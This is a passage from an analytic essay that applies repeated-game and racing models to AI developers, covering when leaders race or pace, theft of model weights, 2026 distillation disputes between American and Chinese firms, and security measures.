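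The best-known study of how the temptation to cheat changes over time is about cartels: Rotemberg and Saloner's *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* (1986). When demand is high, a firm that undercuts the others can win a lot of business immediately, while the punishment comes later, when demand may be back to normal. The cartel in the model therefore sets a lower price during booms, which leaves less to gain from cheating, and its members continue to cooperate at lower profits.

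Rotemberg and Saloner argue that American railroads in the 1880s, carmakers in the 1950s and cement prices all fit this account. The wider evidence is mixed. *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames*, a study of manufacturing industries, finds little support for price wars in either booms or recessions. But it does find that prices in high-margin industries tend to move against the business cycle more than prices elsewhere, as their model predicts.

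AI developers could try something similar. Suppose that one period in ten brings a temporary opportunity that raises the leader's T to 13. The leader would gain 10 by defecting and lose only 8 in present value from the collapse that followed, so the full terms would fail. The agreement might instead let both developers move faster in such periods. If each then gets 2, and the leader could get 9 by moving as fast as possible, it would gain 7 by defecting. The looser terms make peace slightly less valuable on average, so the leader would now lose 7.6 from a collapse, but that is still more than it would gain by defecting.

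Looser terms could also help when temptation grows permanently, if the developers plan for them. Suppose they can fall back on an agreement that gives each of them 2 per period and never lets either gain more than 4 by breaking it. A developer that broke this agreement would lose future benefits worth 4 in present value, so the agreement enforces itself. It also gives the leader something to lose after the full terms end. In the example where T grows by 10 per cent, the developers could then keep the full terms until the fourth period and switch to the looser ones, instead of racing from the start. These two developers can sustain an agreement only if it includes a date on which its safety norms weaken.

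### When racing might end the contest

In all of these examples, the follower survives a breach and can retaliate. Some people expect that advanced AI would let the leader win so completely that the follower couldn't retaliate. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that arms control between the United States and China would be unstable because either side could break the agreement and race towards a decisive advantage. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) quotes this argument and disputes it.

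Return to a leader with a T of 5, an R of 3, a P of 1 and a discount factor of 0.8. Suppose that if it races now, it wins a prize worth 40 next period with probability q. If it fails to win, both sides race from then on, which is worth 5 to it at that point. Defecting is therefore worth:

5 + 0.8 × [40q + 5(1 − q)] = 9 + 28q

Keeping the peace is worth 15 to the leader, so it defects once q is above 6/28, or about 0.21. Without the prize, it would comfortably keep the peace. If its T were 9, it would defect once q was above about 0.07.

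Greater patience might not save the agreement. Suppose the prize is an income of 8 per period forever, which is worth 40 at a discount factor of 0.8. An extremely patient leader would care only about its long-run average payoff, which is 3 from peace and 8q + (1 − q) from racing, so it would race if q were above 2/7, or about 0.29. The folk theorem's result that enough patience makes cooperation possible depends on the same game continuing after a breach. Here, winning the race lets the leader escape punishment, and a more patient leader values that escape more.

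A shared risk of disaster, by contrast, makes racing less attractive. Suppose q is 0.3, high enough to break the peace, but racing also risks a catastrophe that would leave everyone with nothing from the next period on. If peace carries no such risk, the leader goes back to cooperating once the chance of catastrophe reaches about 19 per cent. Two leaders with identical technology could therefore behave differently because one takes the danger more seriously, and a leader confident of controlling whatever it built would be harder to restrain.

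### Do leads last?

A lead that will fade whatever the leader does threatens the peace less than a lasting one. The leader in the earlier example has an R of 3 and a discount factor of 0.8. If its lead will be gone next period, its P will be back at 1 by the time the follower retaliates, so it keeps the peace as long as its T is at most 11. If its lead will last and keep its P at 2.5, it keeps the peace only if its T is at most 5. The danger is that a leader whose lead would otherwise fade might be able to make it permanent by racing now. The same problem appears in theories of war between states whose relative power is shifting.

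*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, models when an early lead in AGI fades and when it compounds. The model concerns two competing economies, but similar forces could operate between companies. The follower catches up as knowledge spreads and the leader's market becomes saturated. The leader pulls away if better technology brings wider use, which generates data that improves the technology, and this loop widens the gap faster than those forces close it. The leader can also pull away by spending its extra income on computing hardware, or if its AI speeds up AI research enough to make progress self-reinforcing.

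The historical figures Sytsma uses to set the model's parameters suggest that a purely technical lead fades within years. Economists usually assume that knowledge from research and development loses about 15 per cent of its value each year. Hardware takes longer to match, since a chip factory takes between 2.5 and 6.5 years to build and a data centre between 1.25 and 5.5. Sytsma also cites an estimate that recent improvements in AI software have been equivalent to doubling computing power about every six months. At that rate, a follower whose software was six months behind could compensate with twice as much hardware, if it could obtain it.

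These figures suggest that a lead in methods alone would be fairly short and that a lead in computing power could last several years, but none of them measures how long leading AI companies have stayed ahead of each other.

In Sytsma's simulations, most leads grow. The gap closes in only about a fifth of simulations, whether the initial head start is three months or two years. A longer head start mainly makes the outcome more extreme. When investment adjusts quickly, the leader's income reaches at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 46 per cent of simulations with a three-month head start and 62 per cent of those with a two-year one.

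These percentages depend on how Sytsma set up the simulations, so they are not forecasts. Sytsma drew the parameter that governs whether technical progress feeds on itself at random from a range in which five-eighths of the values are positive, so most of the simulations had self-reinforcing progress built in. About 96 per cent of the cases with a hundredfold gap involve such progress. The results are more useful for showing why it matters whether AI is speeding up its own development. If it is, a lead of a few months could become permanent, but if it is not, a lead of two years could disappear.

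Sytsma also tested what a follower could do after the leader's income had reached five times its own. In cases with self-reinforcing progress, even a strong combination of restrictions on the leader's technology and hardware prevented the hundredfold gap only 12 per cent of the time. Under those conditions, a follower that waited until a breach had visibly benefited the leader would usually be too late to punish it.

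## Who gains from stealing model weights?

A follower that cannot catch up on its own could copy the leader's weights instead. The wider the gap, the more the follower would gain, while the leader would gain little from stealing the follower's weights. The follower is therefore the main threat to a norm against theft, whereas the main threat to a pacing norm is often a leader with a growing lead.

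### What a thief gets

In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) says that the weights of a leading model probably fill a file of several terabytes. Toner, a former OpenAI board member, heads a Georgetown University centre that studies technology and security. A thief who copies the file gets the model without needing the expert team, the months of research and the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training it. The thief can also modify the model and build on it.

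Stealing a model's weights does not give the thief the people who made the model, what they have learned since making it, or the chips to run it at scale. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) suggests that developers with the most computing power could use more and better automated workers to improve their own methods. A thief with a tenth of the leader's chips could run only about a tenth as many copies of the same model.

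A stolen model also goes out of date. Suppose the follower is twelve months behind and keeps developing its own models separately. The copy is twelve months ahead of the follower's best model at first, six months ahead after six months, and no better after a year. The benefit lasts longer if the follower can build on the copy, but a leader with better staff and more chips will widen its lead again.

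The smaller the leader's lead, the less a rival gains by stealing its weights. In February 2026, Mint's *American labs say China's AI tigers are copycats* reported that Chinese developers had matched American chatbots on certain measures with a delay of as little as a few weeks. A theft that saved only a few weeks would hardly be worth the risk. But if AI starts to speed up AI research, the leader's weights would become more tempting to steal, even with the same gap in months.

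### The payoffs under the non-theft norm

Let b be what a developer gains in a period by stealing from its rival, and c what it loses when its rival steals from it. Assume that the two simply add up. A developer then has these payoffs:

- R if neither steals
- T = R + b if it alone steals
- S = R − c if only its rival steals
- P = R + b − c if both steal

Suppose each developer answers theft by stealing back forever. The critical discount factor, (T − R) / (T − P), then simplifies to b / c, so the threat can deter a developer only if that developer would lose more from being stolen from than it would gain by stealing.

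| | b | c | T | R | P | S | Critical discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of two level developers | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Leader | 0.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Follower | 4 | 0.5 | 7 | 3 | 6.5 | 2.5 | None below 1 |

The leader needs very little patience to keep the norm against stealing weights. The follower gets 6.5 per period if both steal and only 3 if neither does, so it would prefer the norm to collapse. Its payoffs are therefore not those of a Prisoner's Dilemma, and it would steal no matter how patient it was.

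Some followers have even less to lose because they publish their models' weights, so a leader can't threaten to steal them. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, discusses Chinese companies that do publish their weights.

The parity thesis is therefore more plausible for theft than for racing. If developers can punish theft only by stealing back, the norm against theft can hold only between developers close enough in capability that each has more to lose than to gain. Developers further apart need another way to punish theft.

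### How theft affects the race

A successful theft would temporarily make the developers' models equally capable. The former follower would then have something worth protecting, and the payoffs for evenly matched developers would better predict its behaviour. But close contests can be dangerous, judging by the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues. The thief might also be running a system it could not have built and does not fully understand.

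The prospect of theft can discourage a leader from racing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that theft could wipe out the lead, which is one reason to expect less from racing. In its revised payoff table, a party that races alone gets 3, the same as when neither party races, so it gains nothing by doing so.

The effect may be smaller than that. In the pacing example, the leader has a T of 9, an R of 3 and a P of 1. If racing brings a 50% chance that a thief will copy the new model and reduce the leader's T to 5, the leader's expected T is 7, and its critical discount factor falls from 0.75 to 0.67.

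People who play simulated AI races seem to expect theft. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) lists the theft of weights or algorithmic secrets among the most common events in all its games. This is evidence of what the players thought sensible under pressure, but only weak evidence of how often real developers steal.

### Can the victim retaliate?

Suppose one theft is worth 4 to the follower, and the leader can impose a lasting penalty starting in the next period. At a discount factor of 0.8, a penalty of 1 per period has a present value of 4, just enough to deter a follower that is certain to be caught. If the leader has only an even chance of discovering the theft and identifying the thief, the penalty has to be 2 per period. If discovery also takes two periods longer, it has to be about 3.1, which is more than the follower gets from peace.

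The owner is likely to take a long time to detect a theft. SecurityWeek pointed out in 2024 that a skilled intruder could copy the weights without altering the original file, so the owner might never know. A thief can also choose how openly to use the weights. In the model in *Strategically Acting on Information* (2024), acting on secret information makes the other player more suspicious, and that player ends the relationship once suspicion passes a threshold. A follower that suddenly released a model as good as the leader's would attract attention, so it might release a weaker one. That would reduce its gain from stealing, but it could still use the copy privately to speed up its research, where a rival would have the most trouble noticing.

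Even a leader that discovers a theft may not know who did it. Punishment deters theft only to the extent that stealing makes punishment more likely, so a follower that expects to be blamed anyway has less reason not to steal. If the leader would punish a guilty follower half the time and an innocent one a quarter of the time, stealing raises the chance of punishment by only 25 percentage points, and the penalty has to be 4 instead of the 2 that would be enough if the innocent were never punished.

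The thief may also be someone who never joined the agreement. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) examines a scenario where a foreign state steals the weights of a powerful American model. A company can do little to punish a state. If the company retaliates against developers from that country, it may end the peace with a follower that kept the agreement. But if it does nothing, the follower may receive a copy of the weights from its own government.

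Insiders raise a similar problem. In January 2026, an American court convicted Linwei Ding under the Economic Espionage Act, the first such conviction to involve AI, as Toner told the Senate. While working at Google in 2022 and 2023, he had taken large amounts of confidential information, much of it about the company's AI chips. His 2024 indictment accused him of sharing trade secrets with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The prosecution took years and punished the employee, but any company that benefits from such a leak can keep what it has learned.

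Toner describes two other cases. In 2023, an intruder got into OpenAI's internal communications and took information about how the company develops its technology. In April 2026, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American developers. Neither these cases nor Ding's was a theft of model weights. A theft could easily go unnoticed, so the lack of a known case is only weak evidence that nobody has stolen any.

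### Copying a model through its answers

Developers have argued much more publicly about distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a more capable one. They routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. American companies object when competitors distil their models in breach of the terms of service.

Distillation is quite different from stealing weights, although Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom Mint quoted in February 2026, called it "in effect, stealing the weights of our best AI models". Toner explains that distillation can speed up or replace some stages of development, mostly by supplying training data, but cannot copy a model wholesale. The follower still has to train a model on its own chips, and it has to keep sending questions to the leader's model, which gives the leader a chance to notice and cut it off. In the terms used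 above, distillation has a smaller b and a higher chance of discovery than theft of weights.

The accusations grew during 2026. In a February memo to a US House committee, OpenAI accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American work (Liu, *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*, 2026). The same month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its model, Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In June, Anthropic complained to senators about 28.8 million exchanges that it linked to Alibaba (Tom's Hardware). On 8 September, three American security agencies issued an advisory that named six Chinese companies and described distillation as the core of their development strategy (CyberScoop, *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*).

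Two days later, Anthropic published new figures, which Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) sets out:

| Accused company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | More than 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | More than 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | More than 12.1 million |
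| Zhipu (Z.ai) | June to July | More than 3.4 million |

These are the accuser's own counts, and they do not show how much any model improved as a result. Anthropic also had an interest in the policy debate. Liu reports that it used the February campaigns to argue for the chip export controls it had long favoured.

The accused companies said little. DeepSeek had not commented publicly on OpenAI's claims when Liu wrote. Alibaba did not respond to the Chinese newspaper Global Times, according to Chen and Zhang (2026) in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. Moonshot, however, denied that the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from distillation and credited changes to the model's architecture, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). When the White House made similar accusations in April, the Chinese embassy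 called them "pure slander", PC Gamer reported.

Others defended the practice itself. Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told Global Times that distillation is a common technique and that the accusations were meant to hold China back. Chinese officials also called it a standard technique in talks with American officials in July. They were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals as chip curbs bite*. American critics included Elon Musk, who accused Anthropic of having itself stolen training data, according to Financial Express' *'Anthropic has to pay Billions for Theft'*.

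So the two sides disagree about what the rule is as well as who broke it. Some Chinese developers have asked their own regulator where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection of its outputs begins, according to a source in the Straits Times article. To settle this dispute, an agreement would have to cover distillation as well as the theft of weights, and define how much copying counts as a breach.

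It is also unclear how much distillation has helped. In the same Reuters article, an American official called it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Toner also doubts that it is the main cause. If distillation is not the main cause, stopping it would slow the followers without restoring the lead American companies once had.

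### Which punishments remain?

A leader that can't usefully steal back can withhold something the follower wants, most simply by closing a distiller's accounts. In a February memo, OpenAI suggested that its efforts to block distillation had not ended it (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*). Later safeguards may have worked better. In November, Zhipu was late with its next flagship model, and one unnamed source blamed this partly on increasingly effective safeguards (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026).

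Loss of access would be a weaker punishment for stealing weights, because the thief can run its copy on its own machines, where the leader cannot switch it off. The thief would suffer only if it still wanted the leader's later models or something else the leader supplied, such as continued restraint under a pacing agreement.

Legal action works best against people within a court's reach, as Ding was. It is less useful against a foreign company, especially if the conduct is not clearly illegal. In June 2026, for example, American export controls did not cover large-scale unauthorised distillation, as Osmonbekov (2026) noted in Fortune.

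A government can also impose sanctions. In July, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened to add companies that carried out "covert, industrial-scale distillation attacks" to the Entity List, which restricts what American firms may sell them. According to Zhou, the government had not done so by mid-October. It had reasons to hold back, since sanctions can damage the country that imposes them and Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet in November. But failing to carry out a threat gives followers less reason to believe later ones.

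Limits on computing power seem to hurt Chinese developers more than blocking distillation does. In November, the United States began requiring licences for certain overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations told Reuters that losing all access to such computing power could stretch the time between the company's major releases from six months to a year or more. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that blocking distillation mostly affects updates to existing models, while limits on remote computing would greatly affect the large training runs behind new flagship models.

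But the rule covers companies headquartered in China whether or not they have copied anyone's models. Although this can slow a follower down, it gives the follower little reason to stop copying. Officials review license requests case by case, so licensing could deter copying if they approved requests more readily when the customer had no record of it.

### Does better security replace the norm?

RAND's 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, set out five security levels for developers. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, explains that a developer at level 1 can keep out amateurs, one at level 3 can deal with cybercrime syndicates or insiders, and one at level 5 can withstand a state that has made it a priority target. The speaker adds that developers do not publicly state which level they have reached. According to Toner's summary of the report,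 companies could improve in many areas immediately but would need significant long-term investment to resist more sophisticated attackers.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes a similar set of five levels for securing a developer's know-how, and warns that losing that know-how could erode a technological lead. A follower that can't get the weights might still learn enough to build a comparable model.

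Security reduces a thief's expected gain. Suppose that an attempt costs the follower 0.5 and succeeds one time in four. Its expected gain falls from 4 to 0.5 (a quarter of 4, minus the cost). With an even chance of being caught, and no delay, a penalty of 0.25 per period is enough to deter it, compared with 2 before. Without any penalty, the follower would still try unless its chance of success were one in eight or lower. If the gap grew until the weights were worth 8 to the follower, that limit would fall to one in sixteen, so a leader relying only on security would have to improve it as its lead grew.

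The distillation disputes offer some evidence for this. Anthropic says Zhipu first targeted its most advanced model, Fable, but switched to the older Opus 4.6 because Fable's defences were harder to get past, according to Infobae. Better protection made copying less rewarding without ending it. But Toner warns that many measures against distillation would also block some legitimate customers. A norm that followers mostly kept would let the leader protect its models with fewer such measures. Built In's *America's Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* describes how the American rivals OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have joined forces against distillation.

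However, good security could make the pacing norm harder to keep. In the pacing example, the risk of theft lowered the leader's critical discount factor from 0.75 to 0.67. A leader with a discount factor of 0.7 would therefore pace if it feared theft and race if its weights were safe. *Against racing to AGI* notes that AI might eventually help developers prevent cyberattacks reliably, depending on whether it helps defenders more than attackers. Reliable prevention would give followers less reason to steal weights, and so give leaders more reason to race.

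## Would a leader slow down while a rival catches up?

A leader with well-guarded weights might still slow down to let a rival catch up. It would give up its advantage without knowing whether the rival would then slow down too. Fudenberg and Koh find that a profit-maximising leader may wait anyway, even if neither firm ever punishes the other, provided that racing puts enough of the leader's future profits at risk.

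### Two firms and a safety threshold

Each firm in the model chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any moment. The safety threshold is the level of capability that safety research can support, and it rises at a constant speed g, also between 0 and 1. When two firms are equally capable and both pace, they move along this threshold at speed g.

Until a disaster happens, a firm's profit is

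exp(αAᵢ − βAⱼ)

where Aᵢ is its own capability and Aⱼ is its rival's. The number α measures how fast a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β measures how fast its rival's progress lowers it. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. Their profits grow at a rate of α − β if both race, and g(α − β) if both pace.

Development costs nothing in the model, so the only reason to hold back is the shared disaster that becomes possible once the more capable system passes the threshold. Past that point, the hazard, or the rate at which disaster strikes, never falls as that system becomes more capable. Each firm discounts future profits at rate r.

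The firms see each other's capabilities immediately and can respond immediately. A firm therefore gains from defecting only if the race that follows is worth more to it than peace. If its rival discovered its progress only after a delay, the defector would also get the temptation gain from racing undetected, as in earlier examples.

Fudenberg and Koh mostly study equilibria in which a firm's speed depends only on the two firms' current capabilities and the current safety threshold. Unlike a player using a grim trigger, a firm in these equilibria doesn't retaliate for its rival's past conduct.

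### How much risk is enough?

If both firms race and the hazard is a constant h, each unit of a firm's current profit is worth 1 / (r − α + β + h), counting all future profits. The actual hazard may rise as the race goes on. Fudenberg and Koh therefore define the effective hazard as the constant h that would make a race starting at the threshold worth exactly what the real one is worth. They compare it with two cutoffs:

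| Effective hazard | Result | With α = 2, β = 1, g = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not | Below 0.5 |
| From there to (1 − g)α | Racing and pacing are both equilibria | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not | Above 1 |

The lower cutoff is the growth that the firms give up by pacing together. Their profits grow at α − β if they race and at g(α − β) if they pace, a difference of (1 − g)(α − β). When the effective hazard is smaller than this, a race is worth more than peace to both firms. Each firm can also guarantee itself at least the value of a joint race by racing, because its rival can't go any faster. A promise of permanent pacing would therefore fail at this level of risk, even if the firms backed it with threats.

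The upper cutoff is the profit growth that a leader gives up by pacing alone. Suppose the follower will race whatever the leader does. The follower's progress then hurts the leader equally whether or not the leader slows, so slowing from 1 to g costs the leader only (1 − g)α in profit growth. In return, the leader avoids the hazard for as long as its own system is the most capable. If the effective hazard is above (1 − g)α, the leader gains from even a brief slowdown, so permanent racing can't be an equilibrium.

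The two cutoffs differ by (1 − g)β, the benefit a firm gets when its rival also slows down. If the firms hardly competed, β would be close to zero and the cutoffs would be almost equal, so a firm willing to pace with its rival would usually be willing to pace alone. The more each firm's progress hurts the other, the wider the range of risk in which both would prefer to pace together but might race.

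In this middle range, each firm will do whatever it expects the other to do, whether that is pacing or racing. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies described a similar predicament. They warned that capabilities might soon outrun people's ability to control them, but that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helped establish common knowledge that developers might need to coordinate. Such common knowledge could be valuable in the middle range, where a change in expectations would be enough to move developers from racing to pacing. It would achieve little in the low range, where they would race even if they trusted each other completely.

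### When does the leader wait?

In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh call the pacing profile, a firm that is behind always races. The leader chooses how far above the safety threshold to go, then pauses until either its rival or safety research catches up. If safety research catches up first, the leader moves along the threshold at speed g. Once the firms are level, they race if they are below the threshold, pace along it if they are on it, and pause if they are moderately above it.

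Suppose the leader is on the threshold at a capability of 0.2 and the follower is at 0.1. As in the table, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 1/2. The discount rate r is 3 and the effective hazard is 0.9, which is in the middle range. If the leader paces, the gap closes in 0.2 units of time. For each unit of its current profit, the leader expects these payoffs:

- about 0.370 if it waits and the follower paces once they are level
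- 0.3448 if it races immediately
- 0.3396 if it waits, the follower keeps racing, and the leader then races too

The leader should therefore wait for a rival that will stop, and race against one that won't. Waiting is worthwhile if the chance that the rival will stop is at least 17 per cent. This threshold is low because the leader loses only about 0.005 if it waits and the rival doesn't stop, but gains 0.025 if the rival does. If the gap were 0.2 instead of 0.1, the threshold would rise to 48 per cent, because the wait would be longer, so the leader would lose more ground and the peace would begin later.

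At a gap of about 0.29, the leader would wait at the threshold only if it were 100 per cent certain that the follower would stop. At any larger gap, it would not wait even then. A large lead can therefore prevent peace without changing how much either firm gains from racing once they are level.

The leader will also refuse to wait if safety research is too far behind. It would lose a lot of growth during a long pause, and the hazard would continue for most of that time. In the example, even two equally advanced firms would race forever if they had already overshot the threshold by more than about 0.65.

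If the effective hazard is above the upper cutoff, a leader on the threshold will wait however large its lead is. The leader doesn't need to rely on the follower's later restraint, because it would do better by pacing than by racing even if the follower never caught up. A leader that starts above the threshold might still race a little further before it pauses. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, the effective hazard is 0.2018 and the upper cutoff is 0.2, and the leader collects some extra profit before waiting for the follower and for safety research. If the hazard were the same at every point above the threshold, the leader would either wait immediately or race forever.

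The example's units are abstract, but we can convert them to years by assuming that the firms discount the future at 10 per cent a year. An r of 3 then implies that one unit of time is 30 years. On this scale, a racing firm adds about 7 per cent a year to its own profit and takes about 3 per cent a year from its rival's. The effective hazard is 3 per cent a year, and the cutoffs are about 1.7 and 3.3 per cent. A leader with a gap of 0.1 is three years ahead, and the largest gap at which it would wait is almost nine years.

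AI companies hope for much faster growth than this. If racing added more to profits, the cutoffs would be higher, so a firm would pace only if the danger were greater. The model also assumes that when both firms race, their profits grow more slowly than the discount rate, so it can't describe a boom in which profits outgrow that rate forever.

### Does pacing require equal capability?

The pacing profile brings the firms to equal capability even if one starts ahead. The follower's racing also helps to bring about peace. Its progress endangers nobody while it is below the threshold, and the faster it closes the gap, the sooner the leader's sacrifice ends. If the follower developed more slowly, the leader would have less reason to wait. A pacing agreement of this kind should therefore let the follower develop as fast as it can until it catches up.

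The firms don't need to be equally tempted to race, either. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms with different profit functions that can punish each other for past conduct. Two firms that start level on the threshold can pace forever if and only if each values pacing at least as highly as a joint race at every capability level they will pass through. If either firm departs from the agreed path, both race forever.

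Suppose that one firm has an α of 2, the other has an α of 2.5, and everything else is as before, except that the hazard is constant above the threshold. The first firm prefers pacing if the hazard is at least 0.5, and the second if it is at least 0.75. At a hazard of 0.8, both pace, although racing would add more to the second firm's growth. At 0.6, the second firm would race, so the agreement fails. As in the repeated game, whether the agreement holds depends on the firm most tempted to race.

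The result holds only if the hazard never exceeds (1 − g) times the smallest proportional gain in profit that either firm could get from its own progress. With these numbers, that limit is 1. Above it, a firm might prefer to slow down while its rival raced, which would make its threat to race less credible.

### Could the leader keep its lead?

Fudenberg and Koh prove this result only for firms that start level. They don't show whether two firms could pace forever with the leader on the threshold and the follower a fixed distance below it. A real leader would probably prefer this arrangement to waiting for its rival to catch up.

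Part of the proof already covers unequal firms, because it shows that racing forever is a credible punishment from any starting position. With the original profit functions, the rest of the argument also seems to carry over. Suppose the hazard is a constant 0.9 above the threshold and the gap is 0.1. For each unit of its own current profit, each firm would expect:

| | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
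| Both pace and the gap remains | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| The leader waits, then both pace | 0.370 | 0.469 |
| Both race forever | 0.345 | 0.345 |

Both firms do better with a permanent gap than in a race, so the threat of a race could deter either from breaking the agreement. But they disagree about the terms, because the leader would prefer to stay ahead and the follower would much prefer to catch up.

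The follower could test the leader's threat by speeding up. It would still be below the threshold, so this would create no danger by itself. The leader would then choose between starting a race, which gives it 0.345, and letting the follower catch up, which gives it 0.370 if the follower then paces. A follower that expected the leader to give in would ignore the threat. In this example, a leader more than 0.29 ahead would prefer to race, so its threat to defend a permanent gap would be more believable than that of a leader with a smaller lead.

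These calculations assume, as Fudenberg and Koh do, that a gap multiplies a firm's profit by the same factor whether the firms race or pace. If a follower expected to go out of business unless it caught up, it would value a permanent gap much less.

Fudenberg and Koh do describe one agreement where the firms are unequal most of the time. They take turns, with one racing while the other stands still, and if either breaks the pattern, both race forever. For some firms in the middle range, this is more profitable for both than pacing. It requires α to be larger than the discount rate and the hazard combined, so that a firm's profits grow fast enough during its own turn to make up for the delay and the danger. In the earlier example, α is only 2 and r alone is 3, so taking turns isn't guaranteed to work. Taking turns also pushes capabilities above the safety threshold, so it raises the firms'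 profits but exposes everybody to a disaster that pacing would avoid.

### What if the disaster isn't shared?

Both firms restrain themselves only because a disaster would end their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh ignore any other harm it would do, and note that firms that cared about losses to society would be easier to keep to a safe pace. But firms might also care less about a disaster than the model assumes. Suppose disasters could recur and each one halved both firms' profits instead of ending them. A constant hazard of 0.9 would then affect the firms' decisions as much as a hazard of 0.45 does in the original model. That is below the lower cutoff, so they would race, although the hazard would still be 0.9 and each disaster might be just as bad for everyone else.

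The restraint would also weaken if a disaster hurt only the firm that caused it, because a follower might then be glad to see the leader take risks. When a disaster hurts both firms, each can rely to some extent on the other's self-interest. If one of two level firms pauses, the other soon controls the most capable system and has its own reasons to keep that system safe. Fudenberg and Koh use this argument to calculate a minimum payoff for each firm and a maximum chance of disaster by any given date. These limits apply to every subgame-perfect equilibrium that starts with level firms on the threshold, provided that r is larger than α and safety research advances at more than half the top speed.

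### More than two firms

Waiting becomes less attractive as the number of labs grows. Gan calculates how much a month of delay would have to reduce the danger for a racing lab to accept it. The cumulative hazard, where 0.1 means roughly a one in ten chance of catastrophe, would have to fall by 0.050 with two labs, 0.083 with three and 0.106 with four. Each lab considers only the danger that its own speed adds, and each additional rival is another competitor it could take the prize from.

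This assumes that adding a lab leaves the total danger unchanged when all labs work at the same speed. If each lab instead added its own fixed amount of danger, more labs would not always make each one race harder. But in the cases Gan calculates, from one lab to five, the overall risk rises with the number of labs.

Gan is also less optimistic about what one lab can achieve by slowing down. If one of the three labs in the baseline almost stops its capability research, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. If all three almost stopped, it would fall to 6 per cent. When one lab slows down only slightly, its rivals slow down too if the prize is large enough compared with what every surviving lab would get, but speed up if the prize is small.

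Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect restraint to spread more readily. In their model, if one company credibly commits to put more into safety and move more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

Gan's result differs from Fudenberg and Koh's partly because the firms in the two models have different options. A lab in Gan's model chooses one share of computing power for the whole period, so it can't offer to stay slow only if its rivals do. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can adjust to each other continuously. Real developers can also change course, so Gan probably understates what they could achieve by responding to one another. But a leader that has to wait for several followers needs all of them to stop, so a single follower that keeps racing would spoil the result.

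### Would the follower keep up its speed?

Fudenberg and Koh assume that the follower can develop at full speed while the leader waits. In practice, a follower may depend on the leader's progress. It can learn from published methods, copy techniques already shown to work, or train on the leader's outputs. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow the Americans so closely. It concludes that the United States might lose only part of its lead if it slowed down.

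This would make waiting more attractive. Suppose the follower in the earlier example can develop at a speed of only 0.75 while the leader paces, but can still reach 1 when the leader races. With a gap of 0.1, the leader would get about 0.376 by waiting, compared with 0.370 before. It would also be willing to wait on the threshold however large the gap was. Pacing would be worth 0.364 to it even if the follower never caught up, and racing only 0.345.

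ChinaTalk's estimates are uncertain and concern two countries. A follower with good researchers and enough chips might do almost as well without the leader's help. A close follower also has less to learn from the leader than a distant one does.

### Disagreement about the danger

The firms in the model know the hazard and agree about it, but real developers don't start out with a shared view. The baseline assumes a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Gan also considers 25 per cent, and cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates between 5 and 10 per cent. At 25 per cent, a common speed limit would reduce the chance of catastrophe by 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the baseline, so the firms would have less to gain from agreeing to one.

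If developers disagree about the danger, the one that sees the least matters most. Suppose that in Fudenberg and Koh's example, the follower believes the effective hazard is 0.9 and the leader believes it is 0.4. The leader would expect racing to be worth 0.417 and pacing 0.4, so it would race even if the two firms had identical profits.

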